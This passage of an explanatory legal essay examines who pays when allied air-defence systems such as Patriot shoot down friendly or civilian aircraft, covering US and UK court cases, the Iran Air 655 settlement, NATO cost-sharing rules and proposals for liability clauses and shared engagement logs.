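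An older test still gives weapon makers considerable protection. A design claim fails if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. If the US Army had approved a Patriot's broad criteria for recognising missiles, the manufacturer could probably rely on that approval. The test might not protect it if the specifications did not cover the fault. It is uncertain how much of *Koohi* survives *Hencely*, because the *Hencely* majority did not discuss it and a soldier attacked at his own base is in a different position from someone the military has targeted.

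Secrecy can end a case before any court applies that test. In 2003, a Patriot in automatic mode shot down an F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. American service members' families generally can't sue their own government over a death in service. White's widow sued Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, and the Army secretary then claimed secrecy for the system's identification software and the battery's rules of engagement.

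In *White v. Raytheon Company* (2008), a judge of the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts dismissed the family's suit. He accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information, but thought Raytheon could not defend itself without revealing secrets. The company wanted to show that the Army had known about Patriot's limits and accepted them. It also blamed the operators, and said that a radar aircraft had correctly tracked White's jet as friendly but the Army had not connected Patriot to that aircraft. No trial tested these claims.

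In an earlier case over the 1987 attack on USS Stark, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a family's suit against the makers of the ship's missile defences. Judge Winter's opinion held that the family could not prove its case without secret evidence.

British law is somewhat more open to claims about decisions made before a battle. Under combat immunity, the armed forces owe no duty of care for what they do while fighting. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the claimants included relatives of a soldier killed in Iraq when one British tank fired on another. They argued that the ministry should have provided better identification equipment and training. A majority of the UK Supreme Court refused to dismiss the claims at the outset and held that combat immunity did not automatically extend to equipment and training decisions made far from the battlefield. The court did not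 decide whether the ministry had been negligent, and the majority warned against imposing unrealistic duties on the armed forces.

Under this approach, an operator with 25 seconds to stop an engagement would almost certainly be protected, but the decision to buy a system without a reliable display, or to train crews to trust that system, might not be. The families of the Tornado crew shot down in 2003 could have made a similar argument about the IFF failure, which triggered no cockpit warning. Since 2021, however, a British statute has generally barred claims over overseas operations after six years.

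### Payment without admitting fault

Governments often pay anyway. On 17 May 1989, according to its written pleading, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over flight 655. The United States argued in its own pleading that it had immediately announced it would compensate the victims' families. Judge Kleinfeld, who agreed with the result in *Koohi*, noted that the United States had made a point of paying without acknowledging wrongdoing.

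The United States and Iran settled in 1996, before the court had decided the case. Without admitting legal liability, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The amount was $300,000 for each victim who had been earning a wage and $150,000 for each of the others.

The settlement gives a rough idea of what the treaty shares would mean if an airliner were shot down in peacetime. At the same average, 290 deaths would cost about $72 million. A sending state that was solely responsible would owe $54 million. If another ally was jointly responsible because it supplied a bad track, the state that fired would owe $29 million.

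After American pilots shot down two Black Hawks over Iraq in 1994, the US government voluntarily paid $100,000 to the family of each of the 11 foreigners killed. They included British, French and Turkish officers and Kurds who worked with the mission. The NATO Status of Forces Agreement couldn't have covered the loss because it applies only to members' home territory and any other territory in the treaty area to which they have extended it. The families of the 15 Americans killed received ordinary military benefits, and some of them objected that the government had treated foreign families differently.

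Voluntary payments can be quick, and families don't have to obtain secret software to prove their case. But the government that fired decides whether to pay, how much and to whom.

### Outside NATO

The Status of Forces Agreement doesn't apply to the three American F-15Es that Kuwaiti forces shot down in March 2026, because Kuwait isn't a party to it. It also didn't apply to the 2003 Tornado, even though both countries involved were NATO members, because a battery shot the aircraft down over the Gulf region, which the agreement doesn't cover.

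The United States and Kuwait have had a defence cooperation agreement since 1991, but its text is reportedly still classified. Such agreements often contain mutual waivers. In a 2008 agreement, for example, the United States and Iraq gave up claims against each other for damage to property and for the death or injury of their forces on official duty in Iraq. If the agreement with Kuwait has a similar clause, Washington will have to pay to replace the jets itself. Without one, it would have to show that Kuwait had breached international law, or persuade Kuwait to pay voluntarily.

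Civilians would have a harder time getting compensation. Suppose debris from an American Patriot interceptor destroyed a shop in Kuwait City during an Iranian attack. The US Foreign Claims Act lets the military compensate foreigners for many accidents but excludes damage from combat. The shopkeeper would depend on a special agreement, Kuwaiti help or an American condolence payment. If a Kuwaiti missile had done the damage, the shopkeeper's claim would normally be against Kuwait under Kuwaiti law.

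### Agreeing the bill beforehand

Allies could agree on a liability clause for shared air defence before an accident happens. The simplest clause would make the country that fired pay for all the damage. Its crew and government choose the mode of control, so they would have a reason to limit automatic fire near airliners. But the rule could also discourage the government from lending a battery to protect another country's city.

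If the defended country paid everything instead, it would find it easier to attract batteries from abroad, but a small country might then owe tens of millions for an airliner that a foreign crew shot down under foreign rules. The existing 75/25 division is a reasonable compromise between these two concerns.

Track suppliers probably need a separate rule. If every wrong label could cost them 40% of a claim, they might send fewer tracks or hold back uncertain ones, and crews would have less information to catch mistakes. A supplier could be exempt unless it knew or should have known of a fault and failed to warn its partners. The shooter would then pay for some errors it didn't make, but it could recover the money in the cases that matter most, such as when the supplier's officers knew a label was unreliable.

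A clause could also restore some compensation in wartime. Governments would resist promising unlimited compensation, since a few weeks of heavy attacks could drop thousands of interceptors and fragments on the ground. They might accept a capped fund for civilians whom allied weapons hit by mistake. Paying from a common fund would avoid arguments about whose interceptor it was, but it would weaken each country's incentive to be careful.

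Two retired US Army lawyers proposed a different change in their preface to the *NATO Legal Gazette*'s *Legal Aspects of Innovation* (2020). The journal does not speak for the alliance. For autonomous weapons, they suggested moving a commander's liability for subordinates' misconduct to whoever validates and fields the weapon. They had in mind weapons whose reasoning a commander cannot shape, which go well beyond Patriot's automatic mode, but the idea is also useful for deciding who pays within a coalition. The ministry that approved automatic fire for a particular use could pay for the damage, since its officials had months to consider the decision. A commander who used the weapon outside that approval would still have to answer for doing so.

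Applying any such clause would require evidence, which is the argument for shared engagement logs. A log could record each track's source and age, the reason for its identity label, the weapon's mode, and the time of every order or attempt to stop the engagement. If each ally kept a sealed copy, no single government could lose or alter the record unnoticed.

Logs would have a limited effect on how costs are divided. If two sending states fired and nobody could tell whose missile hit a house, each would pay 40% of the claim and the receiving state would pay 20%. The split would be the same if the log showed that both were responsible, and would change only if the log cleared one of them. On a €1 million claim, the cleared state would save €400,000, while the other would pay €350,000 more and the receiving state €50,000 more. The receiving state, which handles the claim, would therefore have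 a small financial reason not to investigate closely.

Secrecy is the main objection. A complete log would reveal radar performance, rules of engagement and national caveats, much of which the US Army refused to disclose in White's case. Allies could let an arbitrator with a security clearance read the log and publish only a finding on responsibility. Article VIII already provides for arbitrators and requires governments to cooperate in obtaining evidence. But claims officials would still have to ask for evidence, and NIK found that Poland's commission had made too little use of the evidence it was entitled to.
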